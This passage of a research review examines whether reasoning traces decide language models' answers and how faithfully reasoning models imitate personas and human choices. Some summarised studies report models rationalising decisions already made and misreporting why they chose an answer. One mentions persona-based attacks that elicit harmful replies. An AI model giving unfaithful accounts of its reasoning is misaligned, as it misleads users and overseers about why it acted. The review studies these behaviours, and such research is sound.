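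They tested four Qwen3 models, and gpt-oss-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. The ranges below cover all six.

| Task | What the model produces | Traces in which the answer never changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | One tool from a fixed list | 87–99% |
| Search query | Words to search for | 54–88% |
| Multiple choice | One of four options | 50–68% |
| Mathematics | Usually a number | 8–31% |

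For the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, Datta and colleagues report that the answer changed in only 32 percent of queries. That figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks, because mathematics contributed half as many queries as each of the other tasks. It also seems to exclude changes that lasted only a few sentences. Counting every change gives about 37 percent overall and 81 percent for mathematics alone.

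If the answer never changes during the reasoning, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the reasoning didn't decide it. The model may have used the reasoning to check its first choice, and might have changed that choice if it had found a problem. Forcing an answer partway through also shows only what the model would say if it had to stop there. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the chance that this forced answer is correct from the chance that the answer at the end of the finished chain will be. Halfway through a trace, a model might answer "wait" if interrupted, yet be likely to answer "build" if allowed to finish.

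In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to test three models on problems in mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. They kept only traces in which reasoning had improved the answer and clearly raised the model's confidence. Their results show where in those traces the reasoning mattered, but because of this selection they can't show how often reasoning matters in general.

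The written reasoning usually matters in one place, the commitment boundary, which is the sentence where the model's confidence in its answer rises most. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, that rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The boundary came 13 to 23 percent of the way through the traces of Google's gemma-4-26B, depending on the problem set, and 43 to 68 percent of the way through gpt-oss-20b's. Much of the text after the boundary was hedging and rechecking, which a reader could easily mistake for a cautious character's second thoughts.

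To test whether the text before the boundary determined the answer, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to five. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary and discarded the rest of the trace, the model kept its answer in 61 percent of runs. When they left that part intact and changed 20 percent of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95 percent. With half of the later numbers changed, the model gave a different answer in 28 percent of runs, so their term for the later text, "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect, is too strong. The model didn't need the later text to reach its answer, but errors there could still change the answer.

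### Choices that involve other people

Mathematics is a poor comparison for Dr Adler's advice, since a long calculation needs intermediate steps. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studies a task closer to judgment. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 played repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The model had to infer from past moves which of five fixed strategies its opponent was using. After each sentence of the trace, the researchers measured the model's belief about the opponent and its inclination to defect.

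The belief generally moved before the choice did. Against an opponent that always defected, the belief settled at a median of 29 percent of the way through the trace, compared with 88 percent against one that copied the model's last move. The inclination to defect reached its final value only at a median of 98 percent. The choice may have been settled earlier, because a probability can keep moving without changing which option is ahead. In the round that the researchers describe in detail, the model came to favour defection soon after the midpoint and did not switch back.

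The model worked out what sort of opponent it faced and then chose a move, which is similar to working out what Dr Adler believes and then choosing her advice. This suggests that written reasoning may also help decide what a character says. But the researchers also decoded concepts such as exploitation and punishment from the model's internal state when the trace didn't mention them, so the written reasoning was related to the decision but didn't contain everything that went into it.

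Other decisions seem to come earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. The classifier could predict whether the model would call a tool, sometimes before the model had written any of its trace. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, the model's behaviour flipped in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model then often rationalised the new decision in its trace.

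*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about whether models comply with a request or refuse it. In four models, most of the thinking justified a decision the model already favoured. Turning thinking on still made three of the models more compliant and gpt-oss-20B less compliant. This may be because thinking changes the decision in a minority of cases, or because turning it on changes the model's initial inclination.

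Reasoning can also weaken a trained disposition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports on versions of Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned on different proportions of harmful material. At 75 percent, the fine-tuning shifted the model's choices about self-interest by 21 percentage points when it answered directly, but by only 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning. Part of the reduction is a ceiling effect, because reasoning brought every version close to the best possible score. Still, a character that shows in a model's direct answers may partly disappear when the model reasons first. A persona set by a prompt might not weaken in the same way, since the model can refer to the prompt as it reasons.

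### Changing what the trace says

Cutting a trace short shows when the answer stops changing, but testing whether the answer depends on the text requires changing the text. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for 50 subjective lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose questions whose answers almost always included a particular item, in this case Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the trace telling the model to leave that item out, and let it continue reasoning.

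The inserted sentence gave either a plausible reason for leaving an item out, such as propagandists' use of Einstein's name, or an extreme one, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Each model produced 100 lists per question in each condition, or 45,000 in all. When the researchers had inserted a sentence, they also asked the model why it had left the item out.

| Result | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
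|---|---|---|---|
| Item included, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item included, plausible reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Item included, extreme reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Model disclosed the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
| Model disclosed the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |

This is strong evidence that text in a trace can control an answer, even when the question has no correct answer and the model starts with a firm preference. So the findings about early decisions don't show that those decisions are final. A model may nearly always favor Einstein at the start and still choose someone else if the text in its trace becomes unfavorable to him.

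The experiment is less informative about whether the justifications matter. Each inserted sentence contained both a conclusion, that the model should avoid Einstein, and a justification. An absurd justification worked about as well as a sensible one on the Qwen models, and better on R1, perhaps because the absurd sentences were more forcefully worded. The models may have followed the conclusion and ignored the justification. Similarly, inserting "I must not recommend this project" into Dr Adler's reasoning would probably change her advice, but it wouldn't show that her rule about second laboratories could change it.

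When asked about the omission, the models usually gave another explanation, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. A user who asks Dr Adler why she said no may therefore get a reason that did not affect the answer.

A trace can help a model even when it isn't a sensible argument. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on artificial school mathematics problems whose traces had been swapped between unrelated problems. The models never wrote a valid trace, but they still answered 82 percent of familiar kinds of problem correctly. The paper warns that the models may still have done useful reasoning internally.

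Across these studies, traces mattered most in mathematics, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the subjective lists, where researchers had planted an explicit conclusion. They mattered least in tool selection and in decisions to comply or refuse, with multiple-choice questions in between. A role-play decision could resemble either group. If Dr Adler is famous enough that the model associates her with saying no, it may settle on "no" at once, much as it selects a tool. If the model has to find her rule in a long profile and apply it to the battery coating, a trace is more useful. Role-play results provide only limited evidence. When Tang and colleagues suppressed the thinking of a model they had trained for role-play, it kept most of its improved score, but that score measured the quality of its replies rather than its choices.

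### Persona directions

The activations might show whether a persona is present while the model reasons, even if the text of the trace is an incomplete guide. Activations are lists of thousands of numbers, one list for each token at each layer of the model. Researchers collect these lists while the model plays a character and again while it doesn't, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, called a persona direction, is the typical change in the activations when the character is present.

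Suppose each list had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) when the model plays a cautious scientist and (1, 1) when it doesn't. The direction is then (2, 0), so only the first number carries information about caution. To score a new token, researchers project its activation *a* onto the direction *v*:

s = (v · a) / ‖v‖

For an activation of (2.5, 4), the score is (2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4) / 2 = 2.5, which is closer to the cautious average of 3 than to the other average of 1. Researchers can also test whether the direction affects behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations as the model writes.

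In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tracked eight such directions token by token as three reasoning models and one ordinary chat model reasoned through multiple-choice questions. The "personas" were problem-solving roles, such as planner, solver and verifier, not characters who hold beliefs. For the reasoning models, the researchers derived the directions from the text after the trace, then applied them to the trace.

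The directions matched the text poorly, although their average pattern looked sensible, with the interpreter strongest at the start and the arbiter, who commits to an answer, strongest at the end. Another language model had labelled each paragraph with the role it expressed, and the researchers checked how highly the activations ranked that role. In two of the four models, these rankings did worse than always ranking the most common labels first. The eight directions also predicted whether an answer was correct about as well as eight random directions did, so their names may not describe what they measure.

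When the researchers steered the models by strengthening or weakening particular roles in particular paragraphs, accuracy rose by 0.8, 2.2 and 4.4 percentage points in three models but fell from 53.0 to 38.5 percent in Phi-4-reasoning. With 504 questions per model and no significance tests, the two smaller gains could be due to chance. The study shows that researchers can track directions through a reasoning trace and steer with them, but it doesn't show that any character is present while a model reasons.

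### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. For each character, they combined five persona prompts with 240 questions, discarded replies in which the model didn't play the part, and averaged the activations over the rest. The axis is the average for the default Assistant minus the average for all the fully played characters. Characters such as the evaluator, analyst and consultant lie near the Assistant end, while bards and ghosts lie towards the other end.

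The axis has causal effects. Steering models away from the Assistant made them more willing to claim a human identity. An unsteered Qwen model told to be an economist said it was a language model from Alibaba. When steered, it said it was born in São Paulo. Preventing the activations from drifting too far from the Assistant cut harmful replies to persona-based attacks by nearly 60 percent, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

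All of these measurements come from answers. Two of the three models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, have no reasoning training, and the researchers turned off thinking mode in the third, Qwen 3 32B. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which builds a similar axis between the Assistant and other personas, also averages over the tokens of the response. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 32B's persona is active while the model writes its own tokens but not while it reads the user's. The trace also consists of the model's own tokens, but the experiment compared the model's turns with the user's and didn't examine traces separately from answers.

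In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Qwen played a broker of inside information. Questions about the broker's background moved it further from the Assistant, and requests for explanations moved it back, until it refused half the time when asked about a fake passport. Calmly analysing a question in a trace is much like giving those explanations, so it might also move a model back towards the Assistant, even in the middle of a role-play, though nobody seems to have measured this.

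Even if someone did, the axis couldn't distinguish Dr Adler from her reckless rival, because it measures distance from the Assistant, and an angel and a demon are about equally far away. Researchers would need a direction for the difference between the two chemists, and they would have to choose carefully which text to derive it from. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compared directions derived from finished replies with directions derived from short rationales for the same choices. Those from replies were more likely to bring in unrelated changes, such as dismissiveness, alongside the intended change in behaviour. The models weren't reasoning models and the researchers had constructed the rationales, but the result suggests that a direction measured on Dr Adler's answers could capture her dry tone along with her caution.

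### Swapping the traces

Neither the voice of a trace nor the activations measured so far can show whether the trace produces the character's choice. If the persona prompt already makes "no" the likely answer, the model may write a first-person paragraph of Dr Adler's worries and then give the answer it would have given without them. A trace in the default voice can still determine the answer, for example by applying her rule in the third person.

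An experiment could distinguish these cases by holding the persona prompt fixed and replacing the trace. Researchers would ask a model playing Dr Adler about the battery coating, replace its trace with one written for her reckless rival or for no persona, and check whether the advice followed the prompt or the inserted trace. Hao and colleagues' insertions come close to this, but no published study seems to swap whole traces between personas.

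Let *q*(c, c′) be the chance that the model recommends building on the result when the prompt names persona c and the trace was written for persona c′. Using the notation introduced earlier,

q(c, c′) = Σₜ p(t | x, c′) · p(build | x, c, t)

These invented figures show three possible results.

| Persona in the prompt | Trace written for | Trace carries the persona | Prompt carries the persona | Persona-blind |
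|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Adler | Dr Adler | 10% | 10% | 77% |
| Dr Adler | Her rival | 80% | 15% | 77% |
| Her rival | Her rival | 90% | 90% | 77% |

Where the personas differ, the total difference is 80 points. In the column where the trace carries the persona, changing only the trace accounts for 70 of those points and changing the prompt accounts for the other 10. In the next column, the trace accounts for 5 and the prompt for 75. The last row is necessary because a swap that changes nothing could mean either that the model ignores its trace or, as in the persona-blind column, that both traces reach the same verdict because neither considers the persona. The researchers should also run the opposite swap, giving the rival Dr Adler's traces, because the split between trace and prompt may differ.

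Many traces name the character, so the researchers would have to change the names, or the model might detect the mismatch and correct for it. They would also need a control that swaps Dr Adler's trace for another of her own, to measure how much the replacement itself disturbs the model. The choice should come first in the answer, or the model could reason its way back to Dr Adler's view before choosing. *HEART-Bench* (2026) has suitable material, with four possible decisions for a described person in each situation, but its prompt puts an analysis before the choice, so the order would have to change.

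A narrower test would delete the verdict that ends most traces and keep the considerations, to see whether Dr Adler's reasons can change the advice by themselves. A model might otherwise copy the verdict without using anything before it, as the models in Hao and colleagues' study may have done. A second test would rewrite her first-person trace in the default voice, with every consideration intact, to see whether the voice matters. If the advice stayed the same, the voice would have had no effect on it, even though the content did.

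If the advice did follow the trace, the model could still have chosen before it started writing, as in the tool-call experiments, and then used the trace to carry that choice to the answer. Making the model answer before it writes the first sentence of the trace would help check this. If it already gave Dr Adler's verdict at that point, her influence would have come from how the model read the prompt, and training it to think in her voice could do little to improve its answer to that question.

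## Do reasoning models choose as the simulated person would, and for the same reasons?

A reasoning trace can determine a model's answer and still lead it to choose differently from the person it is playing. Training rewards reasoning models for reaching right answers, but people misjudge their chances, hold out too long and settle for less than they could have had. To simulate someone accurately, a model has to make these mistakes about as often as that person does.

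### Solvers and samplers

In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) distinguishes between using a language model as a solver, which finds the best move, and as a sampler, which behaves as people plausibly would. A sampler's choices should therefore vary as people's do. If 70 of 100 people would accept an offer, a sampler accepts it in about 70 of 100 runs, whereas a solver for which accepting is the best move accepts it in all 100. A simulation built on the solver would match the majority's choice but contain no refusals.

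Andric tested four models as samplers in simulated negotiations over regulation. In two scenarios, a financial authority bargains with two banks, a trade association and a public-interest group about limits on trading. In the third, an electricity authority and four interested groups argue over who loses power first in an emergency. A negotiation lasts at most 15 turns. On each turn, one party reads its private goals, the limits it must not cross and the last five turns. It then chooses to support, oppose, concede, counter or leave, and adds a short justification. If the parties don't agree, the authority decides.

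Each of the four models played 15 negotiations per scenario with reasoning off, and the three with a reasoning mode played another 15 with it on. In a further condition, all four kept a private notebook under five headings, including the concessions each side had made and the issues still open.

| Condition | Negotiations | Ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off, no notebook | 180 | 1 |
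| Reasoning on, no notebook | 135 | 0 |
| Notebook | 180 | 141 |

Negotiations failed as often with reasoning as without it, but in different ways. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 chose "counter" on every turn of its 45 negotiations. DeepSeek V3.2 looked much more human in the electricity scenario. Its parties softened their positions in 14 of 15 negotiations, and no two negotiations followed the same course, but none ended in agreement. Someone who checked only for variety and concessions would probably think it a good sampler.

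Holding out could be the best strategy when an authority will decide anyway. To test this, Andric also ran rule-based negotiators with no language model. Those that conceded more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. Agreement was therefore possible, but no people played these scenarios, so we don't know how often they would have agreed. Andric's comparison is with real negotiations over US regulations, which reach full consensus in about a third of cases. The notebook doesn't make the Gemini model a good sampler of human behavior either, since 42 of its 45 negotiations with the notebook ended in compromise, which is also unlike people.

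These results show that turning reasoning on can make a poor imitation look better without improving its outcomes. Agreement was already almost absent with reasoning off, so the results don't show that reasoning makes a sampler worse. Andric couldn't check whether the models had considered what their parties would settle for, because the providers hid the traces.

### Risky choices

The solver's answer to a gamble can be calculated, so it is easier to measure how far people and models are from it. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. They presented each pair both as possible gains and as possible losses. They also changed the order of the options, asked for different kinds of explanation, and sometimes replaced the stated odds with a list of past payoffs.

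Their second point of comparison was an imaginary agent that always picks the option with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. For every version of a question, they recorded how often each model, the people and this agent chose a given option. They then calculated the correlations between these rates across versions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

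Three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-value agent. Conversational models had correlations below 0.5, and people had a correlation of 0.14. No leading model was close to people; Claude Haiku 4.5 was the closest, at 0.42, and the reasoning models were less close than the conversational ones.

Ge and colleagues also compared ordinary and reasoning versions of the same open models, and concluded that training on mathematical reasoning is the main cause of the split. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B was much closer to the expected-value agent than the ordinary version was, and somewhat less like people. The thinking version of Olmo-3-7B was also closer to the agent, but slightly more like people, so a model can become more like the agent without becoming less like people.

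People also chose less consistently than the reasoning models. Ge and colleagues fitted a standard formula for risky choice, in which one number describes attitude to risk and others describe decisiveness, meaning how reliably someone picks the option they value more. When the odds were stated, people's attitude to risk was 0.87, close to the reasoning models' 0.81 to 0.87. Their decisiveness among gains was 96, compared with 815 to 1,000 for the models. In this analysis, the reasoning models valued gambles much as people did but almost always chose the option they valued more, as we would expect of solvers. A different version of the formula gives people a very strong aversion to risk, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the cause of the difference.

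Changing the order of the options, or presenting gains as losses, affected people and reasoning models much less than conversational models. So although the conversational models matched people slightly more closely on average, that average includes some choices they made for unhuman reasons, such as which option came first.

The low correlation between people and the expected-value agent isn't typical of all gambles, because Ge and colleagues used three pairs similar to famous ones from behavioural economics, which researchers designed to expose departures from expected value. Three pairs are also a narrow basis for general conclusions about risk.

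### A gamble for Dr Adler

One of these pairs shows how a correct calculation can override a cautious persona. The choice is between an 80 percent chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500. The gamble's expected value is 0.80 × 5,000 = 4,000, so the solver takes it.

Suppose Dr Adler, the cautious chemist, is just as cautious with money. A simple way to describe such caution is to value each sum at its square root, so that each additional amount matters less than the one before. Then she compares

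- the gamble: 0.80 × √5,000 ≈ 56.6
- the certain sum: √3,500 ≈ 59.2

and takes the certain sum. The gamble is worth as much to her as a certain 56.6², or about 3,200.

A reasoning model playing her might write in its trace that 4,000 is more than 3,500, so it should take the gamble. It could then answer in her dry manner that a one-in-five chance of getting nothing is a risk worth taking. This persona-blind reasoning is hard to notice because the arithmetic is right. If the model commits to its answer as soon as it finishes the calculation, as some models did in mathematics problems, a later sentence about her caution would come too late to change the choice.

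The error also shows up only for some amounts.

| Certain sum offered | Expected-value choice | Dr Adler's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Gamble | Gamble |
| 3,500 | Gamble | Certain sum |
| 4,500 | Certain sum | Certain sum |

The simulated person's choice differs from the solver's only when the certain sum is between 3,200 and 4,000. A model that ignored the persona would get a perfect score on a test that used only sums outside that range.

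A better trace would use her square roots and choose the certain 3,500. But if it did so every time, the model would still be a solver, only with her values in place of the usual ones. A real person doesn't always choose the same way. In the kind of formula that Ge and colleagues fitted, the chance that she takes the certain sum is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is the difference between the two values, here 2.6, and β is her decisiveness on this scale. If β is 0.5, an invented figure, she takes the certain sum 79 percent of the time and gambles 21 percent of the time. Someone who wants her advice once may need only her usual choice. Someone who simulates a hundred cautious investors needs the 21 who gamble as well.

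Ge and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning models are strongly inclined to do the calculation. They gave their models no personas, so the results don't show whether a persona prompt could change which calculation the models do. Withholding the odds seems to help a little. All the leading models became more like people when they saw only past payoffs, though the change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because they can estimate the odds from those payoffs.

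### Choosing what to pursue

Much of a person's judgment lies in deciding what to work on, which a gamble doesn't test because its options are already listed. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, a player picks one of six potions, guesses its recipe of two or four ingredients, and learns whether the guess was right. The player can practise one easy recipe throughout or try to learn all six. A surprise test at the end asks for every recipe.

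Molinaro and colleagues first ran the models with an ordinary prompt. In one follow-up they asked three of them to think step by step, and in another they told them to act as the human participants, who were university students.

| Player | Correct recipes during learning | Turns repeating the last potion | Variety of potions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary prompt | 70% | 53% | 1.51 |
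| Gemini 2.5 Pro, step by step | 79% | 30% | 1.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, student persona | 77% | 33% | 1.56 |
| GPT-5, ordinary prompt | 87% | 93% | 0.12 |
| GPT-5, step by step | 99% | 98% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5, student persona | 88% | 95% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 32B, ordinary prompt | 68% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 32B, step by step | 85% | 69% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B, student persona | 68% | 94% | 0.20 |

The last column is entropy, which is

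H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of turns spent on potion *i*. A player who always chose the same potion would score 0, and one who divided the turns equally among all six would score ln 6, or 1.79.

Step-by-step reasoning made all three models more accurate during learning, and so less like people. Its effect on their choice of potions was mixed. Qwen3's choices became more varied, though still much less varied than people's. Gemini's overall variety became closer to people's, but it changed potion much more often than they did. GPT-5 found a recipe that worked and kept brewing it, so it scored 99 percent during learning but only 32 percent in the surprise test, where people averaged 64 percent.

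Reasoning also reduced the differences between runs. The standard deviation of accuracy during learning was 22 percentage points for people, but with step-by-step reasoning it was 2 points for GPT-5, 9 for Gemini and 11 for Qwen3. A set of students simulated this way would be much more alike than real students.

The student persona had little effect on GPT-5 and almost none on Qwen3, while Gemini began cycling through the potions far more than people did. Molinaro and colleagues tried the persona and the step-by-step prompt in separate runs, so we don't know what happens when a model reasons step by step as a student. Telling a model that it is a university student also gives it very little to reason from. A description of how a particular student likes to learn might have had more effect.

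### Before and after post-training

The differences between models and people might come from the trace or from the training that teaches a model to write one. Comparing a model with its own earlier version helps separate these two causes. A base model has learned only to predict text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, which Andric cites, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested base and post-trained models on records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each record contains the instructions and everything one participant saw and did. In one experiment, a participant sees "seaplane" or an invented compound such as "bunkpunk" and presses a key to say whether the word exists.

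The model had to predict each response from everything before it in the record. Binz and colleagues scored each prediction as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's actual response. Lower scores are better: a probability of 80 percent scores 0.22, and 20 percent scores 1.61.

Post-training made the predictions worse in nearly every comparison. The average effect was 0.14 standard deviations for reasoning models and 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions. Both are below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a small effect, but they appeared in all three model families. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap between base and instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

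Binz and colleagues considered whether post-trained models are merely overconfident. If so, their most likely response should match what people did as often as before post-training. It matched less often, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. People use rules of thumb in reasoning tasks. A base model may have learned these from people's writing, and training for correct answers may then remove them.

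The models seem to have predicted the responses directly, without writing a trace. The result therefore concerns how reasoning training changes the model, and a trace could make the predictions better or worse. It also means that a persona's unusual habits may be harder for a reasoning model to reproduce even before it writes anything.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a larger difference in multi-round games. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated two-player games. They read each model's probabilities for the possible moves, so these models also wrote no traces. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions in 213 of 235 comparisons.

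The result reversed in simpler settings. Post-trained models won about four comparisons for each one they lost in games played only once, and about two for each one they lost in choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training teaches a model what people ought to do. Many people do roughly that in a simple game, but they retaliate after several rounds with an opponent who has cheated them, and a model that expects sensible behaviour predicts them badly.

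Differences in the problems and models may explain why the lottery result seems to contradict Ge and colleagues, whose reasoning models matched people's gambles poorly. Shapira and colleagues used 1,001 lottery problems, while Ge and colleagues used three pairs chosen to resemble famous anomalies. The post-trained models in Shapira and colleagues' study were also not mainly reasoning models. People probably follow expected value more often across a thousand ordinary lotteries than in problems designed to make them depart from it.

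Persona prompts didn't close the gap in the bargaining and negotiation games. Shapira and colleagues told the models that the player was naive, expert, fair, selfish or emotional, but with each prompt the base models still won at least 94 percent of comparisons. A post-trained model presumably knows what a selfish player is like, so the difficulty may be predicting how a selfish person would respond to this opponent at this point in the game.

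Binz and colleagues did find a kind of post-training that helps. After further training on part of their data, a model called Centaur predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better than before in experiments it had never seen. But in the potion game it got only 26 percent correct during learning and 17 percent in the surprise test.

The two tests give the model different histories. Binz and colleagues' models predict each response from the person's real earlier responses, which keep correcting the predictions. In the potion game, Centaur was given only its own earlier choices, so one choice unlike a person's could lead to another. A model could therefore be fairly good at predicting Dr Adler's next decision from her laboratory notebook and still run her laboratory very differently than she would over a year.

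### When reasoning brings a model closer to people

Reasoning doesn't always make models less like people. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game with four buttons. One button lights up red 90 percent of the time, and the other three each do so half the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then says which one is different.

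The best guess follows from Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each possibility after new evidence. Each button starts at 25 percent. If button A lights up red, its probability becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.375

and after a second red light it is 0.81 / (0.81 + 3 × 0.25), or about 0.52. The game therefore requires two skills, choosing which buttons to press and drawing the right conclusion from the results.

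Guiomar and colleagues recruited 50 people, 46 of whom played all 100 games. People were right about 61 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for a perfect player. In eight models tested at low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning cut losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points but losses from poor button choices by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press.

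They then fitted a formula to the choices, with separate numbers for how much a player relied on old and recent evidence, how closely choices followed beliefs, and a few other habits. With more reasoning, the models' numbers moved towards people's, especially for the final conclusion. In gpt-oss-20b, the model's activations also followed the changing beliefs the formula predicted. This is some evidence that the model used evidence more like people do, as well as scoring more like them, although different processes can produce choices that fit the same formula.

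The results differ between the button game and Ge and colleagues' gambles because people are close to the best answer in the game but far from the expected-value answer in the gambles. A model that becomes a better solver therefore becomes more like people in the game and less like them in the gambles. The results of Shapira and colleagues also fit this pattern.

This suggests that reasoning would help a model simulate Dr Adler where she thinks like a good statistician and hurt where her judgment is distinctive. If the model itself thinks three test cells and proper controls are enough to start a project, more reasoning of the usual kind is likely to make it surer of that. It could then drop her insistence on a second laboratory as an error, unless it treats that insistence as something to respect.

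### The same choice for a different reason

A model can predict a choice correctly and still be wrong about why the person made it. Reasoning can raise accuracy without modelling how the person thinks, for instance by helping the model find a useful pattern in their past choices. That pattern may be enough to predict new choices as long as the new questions resemble the old ones.

Suppose Dr Adler takes the certain 3,500 over the gamble only because a repair bill of 3,400 is due tomorrow and nothing else matters to her until she has paid it. A model that attributes her choice to a general caution about money, represented by the square roots, also predicts that she takes the 3,500. If the offer falls to 3,300, the model still predicts that she takes the certain sum, because the square roots make the gamble equivalent to a certain 3,200. But Dr Adler now gambles, since 3,300 won't cover the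 bill and the gamble gives her an 80 percent chance of paying it.

When different reasons lead to the same choice, the choice can't show which of them a model used. To find out whether a reasoning trace contains the simulated person's reasons, researchers could therefore look for new cases where those reasons and rival ones lead to different choices. They could also compare the trace with any record of the person's own reasons.

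*Guess What I am Thinking* introduces ROLETHINK, a benchmark that compares a model's account of a character's thoughts with the original in George R. R. Martin's *A Song of Ice and Fire* novels. Its "gold" set has 405 scenes involving 22 characters, with the character's thoughts removed. In one scene, Ned Stark has confronted Queen Cersei with a secret that endangers her children. In the removed passage, he wonders what he would do if another child's life threatened the lives of his own, and admits that he doesn't know. A model might predict everything Ned does next without inferring that he is thinking about his own family.

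In the simplest condition, a model received only the character's name and a short introduction. In another, it also got three relevant passages from the novels. The researchers' own method, MIRROR, has the model recall related events, look up passages about them, predict how others would react, and then write the character's thoughts. Human raters scored each attempt from 1 to 5 on how much of the original thought it covered.

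| Model | Short introduction | With three passages | With MIRROR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1, did no better overall than the other two. The researchers counted R1's trace as part of the thoughts it produced, which gave it more chances to cover the original, yet its ratings were the same as GPT-4o's. Better information about the character and guidance on how to use it helped every model. All of these models are old, so the lack of a difference may not hold for current ones.

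The "silver" set has 211 scenes whose references come from analyses by fans and literary experts. Human ratings on this set were 3.1 to 3.7 with only a short introduction, compared with 1.9 to 2.5 on the gold set. Models may be better at giving a reason that readers would find plausible than at identifying the one the author gave. But GPT-4o prepared the silver references from the analyses, and they are more than three times as long as the gold ones, so the two sets of ratings aren't fully comparable.

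The difference would matter for a real person. Dr Adler refuses because nobody else has made the coating, though many readers would find it plausible that she refused because the sample was too small. If the colleague came back with thirty cells from the same laboratory, that would resolve a concern about sample size, but she would still refuse.

The novels are also famous, so a model may have raised its score by recalling the missing passages from training, without any insight into the character. It couldn't do this with a private individual's unpublished thoughts. *Guess What I am Thinking* also reports that models did better on tests of a character's decisions and motives when they first wrote out the character's thoughts, whereas reasoning lowered most models' scores on the motive test described earlier. Thoughts grounded in the novels may help more than a general instruction to reason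 step by step. But a better score doesn't establish that the thoughts were the character's own, since any reminder of relevant passages could raise it.

### People on average and one person in particular

Most of these results describe groups. Ge and colleagues treated their 360 participants as a single population, and Andric had no individual people to compare with. A model can match a group and still fail to predict anyone in it. Suppose half of a group always takes the certain sum and the other half always gambles. A model that chooses at random matches the group's 50 percent but is right about each person only half the time.

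A model can also match individuals while failing to match their group. If it always takes the certain sum, it chooses exactly as half the members of this group do, but it doesn't reproduce the group's mix of choices. The lack of variety that made the models fail in the potion game could therefore be harmless when simulating someone with very firm habits, provided the model has the same habits. So a poor result for a group doesn't prove that models can't imitate an individual.

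Two of the studies looked at individuals, and neither result is encouraging. Molinaro and colleagues measured how far each run of a model was from the most similar person, across all the features of play they recorded. With the ordinary prompt, runs of all five models were typically further from their closest human match than people were from theirs. The models were therefore not imitating an unusual student in the sample, although the researchers hadn't asked them to play any particular student.

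Binz and colleagues tested personas directly by putting an interview about the participant before the record of the experiment. The interview included details such as age, gender, nationality, education and diagnosis, and summaries of questionnaire answers. Adding it made predictions at most 0.02 standard deviations better or worse. The effect was negligible even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

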